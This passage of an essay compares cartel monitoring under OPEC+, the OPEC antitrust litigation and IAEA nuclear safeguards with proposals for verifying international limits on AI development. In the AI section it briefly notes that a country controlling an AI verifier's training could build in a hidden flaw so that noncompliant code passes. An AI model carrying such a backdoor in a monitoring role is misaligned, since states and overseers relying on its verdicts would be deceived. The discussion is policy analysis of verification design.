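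The production estimates are public, so buyers can read them too, whereas Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to supermarkets. Publishing them does not make them less useful to the cartel. The estimators did not set the quotas, and traders would want their figures even if OPEC+ did not exist. A monitor can therefore help a cartel while also doing ordinary, useful work for others.

### Repayment in place of punishment

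A country that exceeds its quota has to submit a schedule of later cuts to make up for the excess. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025), six countries together exceeded their targets by an average of 252,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025, or about 145 million barrels. Saudi Arabia had fully made up for its excess by then. Iraq and Russia had improved, but Kazakhstan had got worse despite repeated promises.

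The schedules postponed most of the repayment. In September 2025, the six countries planned to cut 256,000 barrels a day in January 2026 and 829,000 in June. The plans in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) raised the January figure to 415,000. Kazakhstan promised to produce 569,000 barrels a day less than its February target of 1.569 million, a cut of more than a third from a target it had often exceeded.

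Requiring a country to offset overproduction with later cuts is a weak deterrent, even if the country makes the cuts. A government that sells an extra barrel today and gives up a barrel next year, at the same price, has in effect received an interest-free loan. By the detection-lag formula, an agreement fails no matter how quickly cheating is detected if a country that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had complied. OPEC+ gets new production estimates every month, and faster ones would do little unless it also penalized cheating.

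In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC members had regularly exceeded their quotas and that there was little sign membership changed how much a country produced. Recent compliance looks better. The six overproducers had combined targets of about 22 million barrels a day in early 2026, so an excess of 252,000 is little more than 1 percent. But that figure depends on estimators the group chose, and some members have much worse records, notably Iraq and Kazakhstan, which S&P Global (2025) called "perennial quota busters".

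### An outside judge of capacity

OPEC+ recently tried to reduce bargaining over baselines by having an outside firm measure how much each country could sustainably produce. The Texas consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton carried out most of the assessments. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) notes that its assessments would not cover Russia, Venezuela or Iran, which are under sanctions. OPEC's secretary-general called the process "independent and objective", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026).

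Iraq rejected the firm's estimate of its capacity, reportedly 4.9 or 5 million barrels a day, and claims 5.2 million. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan also thought its figure too low. On 29 November 2026 OPEC+ endorsed the findings as a reference for 2027 but gave the objectors until the end of March for more talks with the consultants. Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), which quotes the group's statement, reports that OPEC+ will decide on quotas by 6 June.

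The next day, Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026) reported that Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, well above even the capacity it claims. Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported that Iraq's oil ministry denied it was thinking of leaving. The threat was credible because the UAE had just left and had since raised its output, though some analysts credit that rise mainly to the UAE's willingness to take risks during the war with Iran. A state that can leave does not have to accept a verifier's figure, and the other members may prefer a wrong figure to losing a member.

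### Why US courts dismissed the machinists' suit

In 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American trade union, sued OPEC and its members under US antitrust law for fixing oil prices. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* describes the suit as the first attempt to use that law against OPEC. The members announced their agreements themselves, so nobody had to infer an agreement from parallel prices.

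The district court still dismissed the union's case in 1979 under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which shields foreign states from most lawsuits but makes an exception for commercial activity. Williams, in *OPEC's Status Under Antitrust Law*, quotes Judge Hauk's view that OPEC's price-fixing consisted of "sovereign agreements to carry out sovereign acts". On this view, deciding how fast to extract a country's oil is an act of government, even if the government also makes money from it.

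The Ninth Circuit reached the same result on appeal, but for a different reason, in *International Association of Machinists v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (1981). It relied on the act of state doctrine, under which US courts decline to judge a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. A ruling against OPEC could have upset American diplomacy, which the judges thought belonged to the president and Congress.

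Both grounds are weaker today. In 1990 the US Supreme Court limited the act of state doctrine to cases in which a court would have to rule on whether a foreign government's act was valid. In 1992 it held that an activity is commercial if a private business could do the same thing, whatever the government's purpose. Rueda argues that OPEC's conduct is plainly commercial. The reply is that private companies sell oil but do not regulate a nation's resources, and OPEC's production limits look like both commerce and regulation.

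A private company that ran a cartel's monitoring system would have no sovereign immunity of its own. It could argue that a foreign government had compelled it to act, or that it only published estimates for anyone who wanted them. The argument about published estimates would be much harder to make for a vendor that recommended secret quotas to governments.

### What nuclear inspectors report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, each member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors check a plant's records against the material on site by counting, weighing and sampling it. They also seal containers and review footage from their own cameras. Many countries have also accepted an additional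 protocol, which lets inspectors visit places the country has not declared as nuclear sites.

The IAEA bases its detection-time goals on how long it would take to turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

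Rival governments receive very little of what the inspectors learn. The agency must protect industrial secrets, and it does not pass one country's plant designs or inspection records to another. It gives its board of 35 member countries a confidential annual report and publishes short conclusions, such as whether a country's declared material has remained in peaceful use. It reports in more detail on a country it suspects of a serious breach.

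The inspectors also do not decide the punishment. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, the agency checks compliance and refers breaches to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. This protects the inspectors' reputation for neutrality, but it can be very slow, and detecting a breach within a month is of limited use if governments then argue for years. Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light in August 2002. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

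Limited reporting protects the country under inspection, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the agreement itself is harmful. OPEC+, for example, could police its quotas with a monitor that reported only whether each member had complied. The case for the IAEA must therefore rest on the purpose of its inspections, which some governments also dispute.

### Who gains from the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

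The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they tested a weapon before 1967. They may keep their weapons, but every other member must promise never to have any. India has never joined, and its officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. In economic terms, the five hold a valuable position, which the inspectors protect by keeping out new entrants. The five also hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, so they control the most serious penalties.

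Defenders reply that countries without weapons gain more from inspection than the five do, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if it can be confident that its neighbours have given it up too. Argentina and Brazil are good evidence for this. Both had long refused to join the treaty, partly because they considered it discriminatory. Yet in 1991, several years before either joined, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, under an agreement that included no nuclear power.

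Countries without nuclear weapons also helped shape the treaty. Ireland began the campaign for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts, but other countries secured a right to peaceful nuclear technology, regular reviews, and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

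The reply works against the charge that the treaty benefits only the five nuclear-weapon states, but less well against the charge that the bargain is lopsided. The treaty backs the promise not to acquire weapons with inspectors, reports and a route to sanctions, but it sets no deadline for the promised disarmament and assigns nobody to verify it.

### Proposals for verifying limits on AI

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted international tools for slowing AI research, and several groups have proposed some. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says the closest precedent is perhaps the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union. That treaty had detailed verification rules and a 15-year term. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

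Counting weapons is easier than judging software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although an earlier treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will be dangerous.

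Most proposals therefore start with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine on-site inspectors with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a large model requires far more communication between them than running one for customers does. If the treaty's technical body could not determine what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

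*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each meant to cover the others' weak points. They include ways to look for hidden backdoors in chips, to account for the computing a country has used, and to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Such redundancy is sensible if a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes.

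*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that AI systems could eventually review a country's code for compliance without leaking its secrets. A human inspector cannot forget a rival's methods after reading them, but an AI system acting as the verifier could run inside the inspected country, send out a verdict and then be erased. Both countries would have to trust the same program, however. A country that knew of a hidden flaw in it could write noncompliant code that passed, and a country that controlled its training could build in such a flaw.

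Even a good verifier may have less and less time to detect a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long a pause in AI development by the United States and China would remain verifiable. One of its examples is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. If both keep adding computing power during the pause, a secret project needs less time to get ahead.

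Suppose, using invented figures, that at the start of a pause a secret project would need 24 months to gain a dangerous lead, that its available computing doubles every year, and that each doubling halves the time needed.

| Years into the pause | Time a secret project needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 months |
| 5 | About 3 weeks |

If the other country needs six months to detect the project and respond, the agreement becomes unsafe after the second year, even though nobody has broken it. START's notice period would also be too long by then.

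Limiting the number of chips would slow this clock. It would also restrict the supply of a product bought worldwide, as OPEC+ does with oil. The safety case for a limit may be excellent, but chip-making countries could also profit from it.

### Dividing chips and influence

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification tools. No state is known to have done so with a shared AI system, but it is fairly easy to imagine. For example, two countries that make most of the world's advanced chips might use a common AI system to track where each chip goes. A safety agreement might well need that information. But the countries could also promise to sell in separate regions, and the same system would detect any chip that one of them sold in the other's region.

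An AI negotiator for states, like one for labs, could also link a pause to other issues. If one government wants a long pause and the other wants export markets, the negotiator may trade one for the other, and buyers in third countries would be worse off.

Those buyers would have few legal options. An American court might still follow the reasoning in the machinists' case, though buyers could try suing the chip companies if those companies' governments had not compelled them to take part. The buyers' own governments would have a better chance under trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export quotas, and in 2014 the organisation ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths. But the rules have an exception for national security, and the exporting governments would surely invoke it for AI chips.

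A division of political influence would be even harder to challenge. The UN General Assembly can condemn such a division but cannot stop it. The International Court of Justice can generally hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Excluded countries may have more success with economic pressure, especially if they supply machines or materials that chipmakers need.

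Outside countries would have more protection if they helped govern the verifier from the beginning. Most of the countries on the IAEA's board have no nuclear weapons, and they vote on whether to report a breach. A similar board for an AI verifier could limit chip tracking to large training sites and keep export records out of the system. The two chipmaking countries would have little reason to offer outsiders seats on the board, so outsiders would have to ask while the two still needed their cooperation.
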